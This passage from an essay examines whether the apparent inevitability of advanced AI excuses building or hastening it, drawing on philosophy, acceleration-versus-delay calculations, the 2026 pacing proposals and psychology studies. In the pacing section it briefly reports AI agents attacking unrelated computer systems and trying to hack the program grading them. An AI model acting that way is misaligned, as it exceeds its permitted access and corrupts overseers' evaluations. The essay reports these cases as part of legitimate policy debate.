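The argument assumes that people's moral views can improve. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend this assumption in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that humans did not evolve to be permanently tribal. People tend to be hostile to outsiders where strangers bring disease, raids or competition for food, and can become much more inclusive where life is safe and prosperous. Buchanan and Powell count it as progress when people recognize the moral standing of those they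 used to exclude, or stop condemning things that were never wrong. They don't think progress is guaranteed, because hostility to outsiders can return if life becomes dangerous again.

A skeptic will answer that every generation thinks morality has improved, because it measures the past by its own standards. A Dane in 1100 would probably have said that Christianity was an improvement on the worship of Thor. If the old religion had won, he would probably have said the opposite. On this view, people will report moral progress whatever happens, so their reports are not evidence of it.

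That is a serious problem when later people can defend a change only by standards that the change gave them. But critics of slavery could appeal to standards that its supporters already held. In the 1740s the British sang that "Britons never will be slaves" while their ships carried thousands of enslaved Africans across the Atlantic every year. They plainly thought slavery was terrible for the enslaved. As Hopster admits, a demand for consistency doesn't by itself decide who should count, since the singers could have claimed that Africans were different in some relevant way. But that claim was about real people, and anyone who listened to Equiano had good evidence that it was false.

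*The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, a 2022 paper that Hopster co-wrote, sets out eight ways of responding to the prospect that morality will change as much in the future as it has in the past, without endorsing any of them. The right response depends partly on how certain people are about the coming change. Someone who knows that her grandchildren will reject some of her values, but not which ones, has no reason to adopt any particular new value, but she has a reason not to make her present values impossible to revise.

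Suppose people in 2150 approve of being ruled by the families who own the machines, and we could ask them why. They might say that they are healthy, that they can criticize the families without fear, and that they once successfully voted to replace one of the families. We would understand those reasons, and most of us would find them at least somewhat reassuring. They might instead say only that we would approve too if we had gone to their schools. That is probably true, but it would be equally true if the families were tyrants who had written the textbooks.

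## If advanced AI is coming anyway, is it permissible to build it or bring it sooner?

An engineer might think that rule by the machines' owners would be terrible, however many people came to approve of it, and still take a job building the machines. She could say the machines are coming anyway, so her work makes no difference. She would be claiming only that she does nothing wrong by helping to build the coming order, not that the order is good. People made this kind of excuse long before computers existed.

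### The idle argument

The ancient Stoics believed that fate determines everything. Their critics replied with an argument that Cicero recorded in *On Fate*:

1. If fate has decided that you will recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If fate has decided that you won't recover, you won't recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. Fate has decided one or the other.
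4. Therefore, there is no point in calling a doctor.

Philosophers named this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that line 1 doesn't follow from a belief in fate. You may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case you are also fated to call. Similarly, if Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman.

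G. A. Cohen gave Marxists much the same answer in "Historical Inevitability and Revolutionary Agency" (1988). He asked why people who thought socialism was inevitable should bother to fight for it. He replied that they thought it inevitable because of what workers, being rational, were bound to do, not regardless of what workers did. Similarly, an army may be so large that it is certain to win a battle, but only because its soldiers will fight. It would lose if they all went home because victory was certain.

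This answers the idle argument for AI engineers as a group. If full automation by 2045 is certain, that is because thousands of engineers will work on it, so they can't use the result of their work to show that the work doesn't matter. But a single engineer may be able to quit without changing the result, just as a single soldier can leave an army of 100,000, so the argument needs a different answer for individuals.

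### What nobody can prevent

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", a principle they usually credit to Kant. Nobody has a duty to prevent earthquakes, because nobody is able to. The same reasoning applies to AI:

1. People have a duty to do something only if they can do it.
2. Nobody can prevent full automation.
3. Therefore, nobody has a duty to prevent full automation.

The argument is valid, and anyone who has established line 2 can accept its conclusion. But the conclusion is narrow. Suppose a dam is about to collapse and nobody can repair it. The engineers on duty have no obligation to save the dam, but they should warn the town below and open the gates to release the water gradually. They shouldn't blow up the dam while the town is asleep, and the fact that it would have collapsed later anyway wouldn't excuse them if they did.

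People who can't prevent an outcome can still have duties about when and how it happens and what part they play in it. A prison guard who can't stop an execution can refuse to carry it out. An AI engineer who can't prevent full automation can likewise refuse to work on it, so "ought implies can" doesn't rule out a duty to refuse.

Line 2 also tends to blur the difference between what people can't do and what they won't do. A man determined not to repay a loan may accurately predict that he won't, but he still ought to. When the managers of an AI laboratory say they can't stop the race, they usually mean that their rivals won't stop. That may be true, and a single laboratory has to take it into account. But if the managers of ten laboratories each say this about the other nine, the ten laboratories could stop the race together. Rivals do occasionally restrain themselves, as some past limits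 on weapons show. A person who can't end the race alone may still have a duty to help bring about an agreement.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Replaceability is a better excuse for the engineer than inevitability, because it concerns her own job:

1. If she refuses the job, someone just as capable will take it.
2. The same system will then exist on the same date, with the same effects.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes things worse than they would otherwise have been.
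4. Therefore, it isn't wrong for her to take the job.

Lines 1 and 2 are rarely exactly true. Companies that offer enormous sums for individual researchers evidently don't think the next applicant would do just as well. Even a small difference can matter when it affects everybody. Suppose 1,000 engineers contribute equally to bringing full automation forward by a year. Each brings it forward by about nine hours, which across eight billion people adds up to about eight million more years of life spent under full automation. An engineer who thinks full automation will be terrible can't dismiss that contribution as negligible.

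The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed such excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds 100 beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one, so every bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover divided the harm among the bandits, holding each responsible for a hundredth of every villager's hunger, which adds up to one whole lunch, the same as the week before.

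That is a good answer to people who say their contribution is too small to matter, but it doesn't answer people who say that somebody else would have made it. Glover took this second excuse more seriously. He quoted the Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who held that a brave person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can make sure it doesn't enter through him. Many people admire this attitude, though it can be self-indulgent if other people suffer as a result. Glover also pointed to side effects. For example, when a respected scientist agrees to work on a weapon, the next scientist finds it easier to agree.

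Derek Parfit rejected line 3 in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each gunman can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, so line 3 implies that neither did anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here includes both gunmen but not a bystander.

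Suppose three laboratories are each about to finish a dangerous AI system. If only one withdraws, the other two will still release theirs, but if all three withdraw, nobody will release one. On Parfit's view, the three laboratories together cause whatever harm follows, and none can excuse itself by saying that the other two would have released theirs anyway.

But Parfit did think replaceability was relevant. In another of his examples, a flood has trapped 100 miners, and four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself, in which case a fifth volunteer would take your place. Parfit thought you should save the ten, and that it would be silly to stay just to have a share in the larger rescue.

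The difference is that leaving the platform does some good, while firing the second bullet does none. A laboratory that uses replaceability as a defense therefore has to show both that a rival would build the same system and that its own participation does some good.

### The careful builder

Bernard Williams described someone in this position in 1973. George is a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but needs work, and a laboratory that makes them offers him a job. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with much more enthusiasm, so George could slow the research down by accepting. Williams thought this didn't settle the matter, because that reasoning treats George's deepest commitments as just one more item in the calculation. But the chance to slow the research is still a serious reason to take the job, and it depends on George being different from the man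 who would replace him.

Anthropic defends itself in a similar way. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company argued a pause by one laboratory alone would change who leads the field without producing the wider deliberation needed. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can make the whole industry safer than it would be without that company. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they also compete with it for staff. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

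This argument is better than "someone else will build it", and nearly its opposite. Amodei writes that the size of the risk is something "we could change with our actions". If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds AI and how. But then a laboratory is also responsible for any harm its presence adds. Amodei acknowledges this problem. His method works best for a company in the lead, and he writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

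Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 percent without a careful laboratory. Rivals copy the laboratory's safety methods, which lowers the chance by 4 percentage points, but the laboratory also speeds up the race, which raises it by 3. The laboratory has then done some good, because the chance falls to 19 percent. If the faster race adds 6 points instead, the chance rises to 22 percent, and the world would have been safer without the laboratory, however careful its staff were.

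Nobody can check these numbers directly, because nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic was never founded. Amodei thinks the company's record supports its strategy, and says it has repeatedly given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is also winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei could still be right, but Anthropic's stake in the answer is a good reason to want someone else to make the estimates.

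Another difficulty is that every laboratory can think of itself as the careful one. OpenAI's founders worried about Google, and several of OpenAI's senior staff later left to found Anthropic, partly because they worried about OpenAI. Each group may have been right about the one before it, but if everyone who distrusts the existing laboratories starts a new one, the race becomes more crowded.

A careful builder has a stronger case if it says what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Similarly, George's defense fails if he ends up working as enthusiastically as the man he replaced.

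Mechanize's founders, Barnett and colleagues, can't easily defend building AI on the grounds that a careful company would do it better. They hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "in roughly the same way" regardless of what people choose. If so, a careful company can mainly change when AI arrives, but not very much about how it arrives.

### Hasten or wait

Mechanize argues in an essay that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. The essay ends by advertising for software engineers who want to "help accelerate the inevitable". Those engineers can't say that their work makes no difference, since they would be hired to bring full automation sooner.

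Borretti remarks in *On Inevitability* that the certainty of death is no reason to die today. This is a good reply to anyone who treats inevitability as a reason to hurry, but most people want to postpone death. A woman who is certain to receive a large inheritance may reasonably want it this year. Whether it is reasonable to want an inevitable event sooner depends on whether the event is good and whether waiting will improve it.

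A simple calculation can combine these considerations. Suppose a good version of full automation is worth 100 units and a bad version is worth nothing. Suppose also that the chance of a good version is 80 percent if companies hasten automation, and 85 percent if they delay it by five years to make it safer. Each year gained by hastening adds *b* units, but only if the outcome is good, because reaching a bad outcome early has no benefit.

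- Hastening is worth 0.80 × (100 + 5*b*), which is 80 + 4*b*.
- Delaying is worth 0.85 × 100, which is 85.

Hastening is better only if 4*b* is more than 5, so *b* must be more than 1.25. That means getting there a year sooner must be worth more than 1.25 percent of the total value of a good outcome. If a bad outcome is worth minus 100 instead of 0, hastening is worth 60 + 4*b* and delaying is worth 70, so *b* must be more than 2.5.

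Full automation arrives in all of these cases, so its inevitability can't be a reason to choose one over another. If anything, inevitability is a reason for patience. Suppose a delay carried a 10 percent chance that full automation would never arrive, and that this outcome too would be worth nothing. Delaying would then be worth only 76.5 in the original example, and hastening would be better even if *b* were zero. The risk of never getting full automation gives people who want it a reason to hurry, but people who are sure it is coming don't have that reason.

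The size of *b* depends partly on how far ahead we look. If the 100 units are spread evenly over 1,000 years, one extra year is worth 0.1, and waiting is much better. If we count only the next 50 years, one extra year is worth 2, and hastening is better. The two choices are equally good at 80 years. But this leaves out the people who will die during the wait, who are the main reason some serious writers want to hurry.

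### The people who would die waiting

Barnett (2026), one of Mechanize's founders, argues for accelerating AI without relying on inevitability. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he bases his case on what AI could do for the billions of people alive today, especially through faster medical progress. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by only one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die during those ten years.

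The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar case in more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, aging and other causes. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI would have saved all of these people, a year's delay would lead to no more deaths, on average, than raising the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.8 percentage points. So if we count only the lives of people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

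Both of Barnett's judgments fit this rule. Ten points is far more than enough to justify a one-year delay, and one point is far less than the eight or so required to justify a ten-year delay. His figure of nearly a billion deaths looks high, since 62 million a year comes to 620 million in a decade, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a year of delay would improve safety. Barnett thinks it would help very little. He considers the risk of extinction very low to begin with, and he argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. This argument is persuasive for faults that a company can survive and learn from. But the delay is supposed to reduce the risk of a failure that kills everyone, which would leave no one to learn from it.

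Barnett also leaves out future generations, because he doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. In a reply to the essay, Charlie Guthmann pointed out that some long-run effects are easier to predict than others. An observer five million years ago who knew that humans were coming couldn't have predicted much about chimpanzees, but might have guessed that their numbers would fall. We also don't need to look billions of years ahead to include future people, since we can predict fairly safely that if everyone dies in 2035, nobody will be born in 2060.

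Bostrom explicitly restricts his analysis to people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If the only choice is to launch it immediately or never, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

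That number depends on treating "never" as the only alternative. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety research makes progress, waiting is often best, though usually for less than ten years. The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate, since an early launch is better if progress is very slow and waiting achieves little, and a fairly early one is better if progress is very fast and a short wait is enough. Under many assumptions, he recommends moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

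These results can be sensitive to simplifications. In Bostrom's timing model, a person's chance of dying is the same every year. A life expectancy of 40 years would make that chance 2.5 percent, so about 12 percent of people would die during a five-year delay. With the odds from the earlier example, a person alive today would have about a 75 percent chance of reaching a good outcome after the delay, compared with 80 percent if companies hurried. But only about 0.8 percent of people actually die each year, because so much of the world's population is young. At that rate, the chance after a delay would be about 82 percent, slightly higher than if companies hurried.

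In a note with an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says the paper omits important factors needed to decide which timing is best overall. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks this caveat is inadequate for a paper that policymakers might act on. The analysis leaves out future generations, whom he cares about. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. His most important objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and since an AI company's actions would affect everyone, Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first.

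The surgery comparison seems to depend on consent. One reply is that delay also happens to people without their consent. A man of 80 who would gladly take the risk could die because a majority of younger people preferred to wait. But people usually need a stronger justification for exposing others to a new danger than for failing to rescue them from an existing one. A doctor must not operate on a dying patient who refuses, even if the doctor is right about the odds.

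### The 2026 dispute over pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Zvi emphasizes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

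The signatories wanted a government to act because they thought the companies were stuck in a race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down rather than race. But each does better by racing, whatever the others do, because it gains the lead if they slow down and avoids falling behind if they don't.

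The replaceability argument, "a rival would build it anyway", depends on a prediction about rivals that an enforceable agreement could make false. An engineer who sincerely relies on that prediction has an unusually strong reason to support such an agreement. If she says she builds AI only because others would, but opposes every attempt to restrain them, she must have some other reason for building it.

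*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside their offices with roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democracies would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

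Amodei thinks a delay would be useful now but wouldn't have been in 2023. He says the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

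If that is true, the delay easily meets the threshold of 0.8 percentage points a year. Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he accepts the main harm of delay that Barnett and Bostrom point to. He disagrees with Barnett about what people could learn in the extra time.

Karpf, whose article answered the September essay, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A leading company might favor a speed limit partly to keep its lead. The White House adviser David Sacks made a related complaint when he called Amodei's later plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. Both complaints would be good reasons to have someone other than Amodei set the limit, but they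 don't show that the limit is a bad idea.

Amodei's later plan, published in November, would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the government block training or releases that present an unacceptable risk. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its next ones. This waiting period is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can understand them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

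In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) welcomes the waiting period but wants much more. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated how long several measures would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to the full automation of AI research | Delay to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
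| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

They also estimated that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though they suspect this is slightly too low. All these figures are midpoints of very wide ranges and depend on companies keeping to the waiting periods throughout.

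By the earlier rule, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. That is a small reduction to anyone who takes the risk seriously. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about eight points. Someone who puts the total risk at 30 percent could easily accept that delay, but someone who puts it at 2 percent couldn't, because the risk can't fall by more than two points.

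Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government proved determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a serious reason, because a delay that let a dictatorship take the lead could lower the chance of a good outcome in the earlier calculation from 80 percent to 75, instead of raising it to 85.

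But a pause could be desirable even if it is infeasible. If a pause is desirable and the obstacle is that rivals won't agree to it, the people who lead AI companies have a duty to help change that. Amodei tries to do this with his proposals to coordinate with China, although Lifland thinks he gives them too little attention. The claim that advanced AI is inevitable doesn't support Barnett's, Amodei's or Lifland's position. The three disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, how quickly researchers can make it safer, and what governments will do in the meantime.

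### Preparing for what may come

A forecast doesn't need to be nearly certain to give people a duty to prepare. Suppose a finance ministry thinks there is a 20 percent chance that most wages will disappear by 2045. That outcome isn't inevitable, but it would be irresponsible to ignore it. Many governments pay for pensions and health care largely by taxing wages, so they would lose much of their revenue just as millions of people lost their incomes. The ministry could work out now how to tax capital instead and how to pay people with no other income. It could also try the payments in one region to see what goes wrong.

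It makes sense to start early because governments are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He notes that AI systems went from barely writing a working line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in four years. Legislatures often take longer than four years to reform a single tax.

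Borretti thinks such preparation is futile. Like Garfinkel, Borretti expects the state to lose its reasons for supporting citizens whose work it no longer needs, and thinks AI surveillance would make such a state almost impossible to overthrow. Borretti concludes that laws and institutions can't solve this problem, and that the only solution is to not build superintelligence. Borretti says people who think superintelligence is inevitable never consider that solution and keep looking for others that don't exist.

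Some evidence suggests that the payments would be fragile. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it roughly in half because the state was short of money, even though Alaskans could still vote and go on strike. A government might do better to give people shares in the AI economy that they own outright, and to do it while it still needs their labor. Borretti would reply that property rights are also only laws, and that may be right in the long run. But institutions do sometimes protect people who lack economic power. Democracies pay pensions to retired people, most of whom produce very little, though it helps that retirees vote and that workers expect to retire too.

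If Borretti is right, though, preparation isn't enough, which strengthens the case for preventing or postponing superintelligence. But it doesn't show that preparation is a mistake. A town beside a river can build a flood wall and also buy insurance, and it shouldn't cancel the insurance just because the wall is the better solution. The mistake Borretti describes is to prepare for superintelligence and then stop thinking about how to prevent or postpone it.

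Preparation can also go wrong by relying too heavily on one forecast. Since writers disagree about whether private owners, the state or the machines themselves will end up in control, governments should prefer measures that would be useful in more than one case. A reliable way to pay every citizen would help whether the money came from taxes on private companies or from state-owned companies. Governments should not close teacher training colleges in the expectation that machines will soon do the teaching, because that would leave a country without teachers if the forecast were wrong and force it to automate its schools even if parents hated the result.

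Ethicists use the term "anticipatory ethics" for the attempt to identify the moral problems of a technology before it arrives, while people can still change it. David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when people don't yet know what it will do, but hard to change by the time they know. A city in 1900 could easily have restricted cars, but few people foresaw suburbs where residents would need a car to buy milk. By 1960 the effects were clear, but changing them would have meant rebuilding the city.

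Anticipatory ethics works best when it considers problems close to existing machines and institutions. For example, many employers already use software to sort job applications. If most of them bought the same AI system, one mistake in it could shut the same person out of thousands of jobs. We can foresee that problem now, and a government could require employers to let rejected applicants appeal to a human. It is much harder to say anything useful about the right constitution for a fully automated country in 2150, because we know so little about its machines, people or neighbors.

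In "If and Then" (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann identified another danger in speculative writing about nanotechnology. Writers say that *if* some technology arrives, it will raise an urgent problem. A few lines later they drop the "if" and demand action on the problem as though the technology were certain to arrive. Someone who begins with "if machines do all the work, people will need new sources of self-respect" can easily end up worrying more about people who might be unemployed in 2045 than about people who are out of work today.

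Governments can guard against this by making their plans conditional on the forecast coming true. A legislature could pass a law that starts payments to every citizen only if wages fall below, say, 40 percent of national income. The payments would then start without years of debate if the forecast is right, and the law would cost very little if it is wrong, leaving money for people who need help now.

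## Does believing that an outcome is inevitable make people approve of it?

Psychologists call the tendency to judge an outcome more desirable as it comes to seem more likely anticipatory rationalization. Suppose a woman becomes convinced that machines will do virtually every job by 2045, and a month later she minds less than she did. She may only have got used to the idea, which would be anticipatory rationalization, or she may have learned something about the benefits. If this tendency is common, it could help explain why endpoint arguments persuade people even when nobody has supplied a bridge premise.

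### Bush, Gore and tuition fees

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested for this tendency in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. They gave a short survey to 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. It opened with a forecast from experts who had supposedly predicted the last four elections to within 1 percent. Some people read that Al Gore would win by 51 percent to 43, some that George W. Bush would win by the same margin, and others that the result would be closer or a tie. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable it would be for each man to become president.

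Republicans rated a Bush or Gore presidency as more desirable when they had read that that candidate was likely to win. Democrats rated a Gore presidency as less desirable when he was behind, but the evidence that they rated a Bush presidency as more desirable when he was ahead is weak, and the test statistic printed for that result doesn't match its stated significance. Independents and undecided voters showed no reliable change. Kay and colleagues think that people adjust their views only when they have something at stake.

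The paper gives no standardized effect sizes, but a rough calculation from its figures suggests that the forecasts explained about 6 percent of the variation in people's ratings, while party explained well over a third. Democrats who read that Bush would win still typically rated him far lower than Republicans did.

An election forecast also tells people how popular a candidate is, so some participants may have been following the crowd. In the second study, which avoided this problem, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees. Depending on the version, the change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students rated a large change as more desirable the more likely it was, even if it was an increase, but the odds made no difference to how they rated a small change.

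Full automation would affect nearly everyone, so people might rationalize it. But nobody in these studies read that an outcome was inevitable, and the highest probability given to the students was 80 percent.

### Certain bans and likely bans

How certain an outcome seems affects whether people approve of it. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) starts from two well-supported findings that seem to conflict. People often talk themselves into liking what they are stuck with, but they also tend to want a thing more when someone tries to take it away, a response psychologists call reactance.

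In the first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third that it would do so if officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Among students who drove often, those who thought the change was certain liked it more than the first group did, and those who thought it was only probable liked it less, with standardized coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40. Students who rarely drove showed neither effect.

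In the second experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a cell phone while driving. For half of them the ban was in the United States, and for the other half it was in India, where it wouldn't affect them. Those who thought the American ban was certain to happen attached less importance to using a phone at the wheel than those who read that the Indian ban was certain. When there was some chance that officials would reject the ban, people facing the American one attached more importance to using a phone, even if they had read that the chance was quite small.

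This result seems to conflict with the tuition study, in which approval rose as the odds went from 20 to 80 percent. Perhaps the difference is that a ban takes away something people already do, and objecting might still stop the ban. But that can't be the whole explanation, because voters can also affect an election. Both experiments were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second.

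If the pattern applies to AI, people might resist full automation harder when they hear it is very likely, but start to accept it when they hear it is certain. A company that wanted acceptance would then have a reason to say "inevitable" even if its evidence supported only "likely". This is speculative because losing one's livelihood is a much bigger change than driving more slowly. Laurin and colleagues doubt that people would rationalize every restriction that is certain to take effect, and give the example of a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages.

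### When the change arrives

Kristin Laurin later studied real changes in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). The first was San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents just before the ban began and 50 the following week, and the second group viewed the ban more favorably. The groups were small and made up of different people, so this study alone would prove little.

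The second was a ban on smoking in Ontario's parks and on its restaurant patios. Smokers there first estimated how much of their smoking they did in those places. About half of them answered again two days before the ban took effect, and the rest two days after. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that the first group gave much the same estimates as before. The second group said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first estimated, as if the ban restricted them little.

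In the third study, the only one whose design and analysis Laurin registered in advance, 621 Americans gave their opinions of Donald Trump twice before his first inauguration and once in the three days after it. After the inauguration, their opinions were nearly twice as likely to have improved as to have worsened. The shift also appeared among people who had wanted another candidate and among people who thought Trump had performed badly at the ceremony.

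Everyone had known for weeks that Trump would take office, so something about the presidency becoming real, rather than more likely, seems to have changed these people's opinions. If full automation had the same effect, approval would rise in the week it arrived, before anyone knew what living with it was like. That increase would not be evidence that automation was good.

The size of the effect seems to depend on the issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that support for same-sex marriage shifted less after the Court legalized it.

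There seems to be no direct replication of the 2002 study, a serious gap for such an often-cited finding. Attempts to replicate related work have failed. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat a 2005 study by Kay and others on how people defend the social system they live under. Neither of its two experiments, both run in Japan, found the predicted effects. Dozens of laboratories also failed to reproduce a central result of cognitive dissonance theory, on which Kay and colleagues partly relied. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails what to conclude and not to conclude*, fairly replies that the failure concerned one experimental method and doesn't disprove the theory. Anticipatory rationalization is probably real and probably modest, but the evidence for it still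 comes from a few studies by one circle of researchers.

### Expecting AI and opposing it

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies how inevitable AI appears and then measures whether people approve of it. The closest studies tested other kinds of messages. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues found in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* that Americans supported AI more after reading about it as social progress than after reading about it as a Pandora's box. But the progress message presents AI as good, so the study can't show how people respond when they learn only that AI is coming. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments on 7,867 American adults, but they tested messages about what AI is and how it can be biased.

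The missing experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same automated economy to all participants, tell a third of them that it is certain, a third that it is likely and a third that it depends on what voters decide, and then ask everyone how good that economy would be.

Until someone does this, the only evidence comes from surveys. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans about 71 things AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Across the 71 items, perceived risks and benefits explained 96.4 percent of the variation in value, and likelihood had no significant relation to it. If expecting something from AI strongly led people to approve of it, the items rated likelier should have been rated more valuable. A weak effect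 could still exist and not show up, because the likelier items might have been worse to begin with.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, is more direct. It defined superhuman AI as AI that far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks.

| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected people to develop it | 75% | 67% |
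| Expected something to prevent it | 15% | 23% |
| Wanted no development, or none until it is shown to be safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Wanted development to continue normally or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

Since 67 and 64 percent add up to 131, at least 31 percent of respondents must have both expected superhuman AI and opposed developing it under current conditions. Expecting it was not enough to make these people approve of it. Knowing more about AI didn't produce approval either. Among respondents who knew most about what AI can already do, 77 percent expected superhuman AI and 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to build it. Among those who knew least, the figures were 54 and 48 percent.

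A single survey can't show how expecting AI affects people's opinions. If the 31 percent had thought someone could stop superhuman AI, they might have objected even more strongly. They might also have objected less, as the experiment on phone bans suggests, since most of them presumably thought superhuman AI was likely but not certain. To find out, researchers would have to change people's expectations, or at least follow the same people for years.

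The wording may also have affected the answers. Respondents first read that critics warn of "extreme risks" and that supporters promise "enormous benefits". The survey's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, had organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and it announced these results as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). But a different pollster found similar caution that summer. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent of 1,509 adults favored a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, and 16 percent opposed one.

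### Options that drop out of the discussion

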